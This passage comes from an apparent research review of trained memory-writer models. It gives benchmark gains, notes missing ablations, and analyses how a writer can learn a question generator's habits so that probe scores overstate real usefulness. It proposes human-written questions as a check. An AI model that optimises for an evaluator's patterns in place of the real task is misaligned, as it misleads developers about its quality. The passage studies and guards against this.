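| LongMemEval | +26.0 | +2.0 | 0 | −5.0 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | +10.8 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Travel | +16.6 | +26.3 | −1.9 | +14.8 |
| Shopping | +3.9 | +3.3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Code memory | +16.1 | +20.8 | +5.0 | +17.3 |
| Average | +13.8 | +10.2 | +1.5 | +5.9 |

The gains on Mem0 and Hy-Memory may partly come from learning to produce valid entries in those formats. Learning the format can't explain the improvement on EverMemOS, because the writer wasn't trained on that format. On EverMemOS, the writer's scores rose most on travel and code and fell 5 points on LongMemEval, but the sample had about 100 questions, so that loss could be due to chance.

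This is the best evidence in the report so far that a trained writer can take better notes without knowing the question, on benchmarks and with a framework that weren't part of its training. It is weaker evidence that the probes caused the improvement, because Fei and colleagues ran no version without them. They also didn't test removing the traps, the growth penalty or the separate credit for each chunk. They don't report the score after the first stage of training, but the larger teacher model averaged 51.6, so imitation alone probably doesn't account for the whole gain. They don't report how long the notes were either, so the trained writer may have stored more than the base model did. They haven't yet checked the training conversations for overlap with the benchmarks.

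### The habits of a question generator

In the retention condition, the chance that a question is about a given fact now depends on the question generator, which can favor some kinds of facts over others. Hardalov and colleagues found that generated questions neglected tables, and MemTrain's questions are limited by design to entities.

Fei and colleagues tested how much of a conversation to show the model that writes their probes. It normally sees the current chunk in full and a list of facts from the previous two chunks. When they gave it the entire history instead, it extracted vaguer facts. With the shorter context, it produced 25% more proper nouns and 59% more numbers per fact. Probes written from the full history would have rewarded vaguer notes, and the training scores would not have revealed the problem.

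A writer can learn such habits without seeing the probes. Hy-Memory keeps at most three ordinary probes for each chunk of about ten turns. Over tens of thousands of chunks, a writer can learn which kinds of remark usually lead to a probe and which never do. Hiding the answers from the reader prevents cheating on a particular question, but it doesn't stop the writer from learning these patterns. Cartridges may learn the generator's habits even more directly, because the published loss covers the tokens of the generated questions as well as the replies.

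Laguna and colleagues' router also depends on the generator, because it measures relevance by a question's similarity to the self-study questions. If a question about the document is unlike any that the generator produced, the router may classify it as irrelevant and remove the document altogether, even if the cartridge holds the answer.

Generated questions can differ from real ones in form as well as subject. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares the two in a working search system. Real users typed about 7 words on average, usually a few keywords, while the generated queries averaged 10 to 20 words and had a richer vocabulary. More than 90% of the generated queries seemed to need help from a language model before the system could find the right article, compared with 27.8% of the real ones. A developer who had relied on the generated queries would have built the wrong system, though the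 experiment concerns search rather than compression.

The benchmark questions didn't come from the training generators, so Hy-Memory's gains on LoCoMo and a cartridge's translations from Kalamang can't be due only to training on the kinds of questions a generator tends to produce. But most benchmarks also test names, dates and figures more than other details, so a memory writer can leave out those other details without the benchmark revealing it.

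A more direct test would add questions from a second source. A developer could ask people who will use the notes to write down what they need from a sample of conversations, before they see any notes. The trained and untrained writers would then take notes of equal length, and a reader would answer both the generator's probes and the people's questions. If training raised the score by 20 points on the probes but only 5 on the people's questions, the writer would have learned mostly which questions the generator tends to produce.
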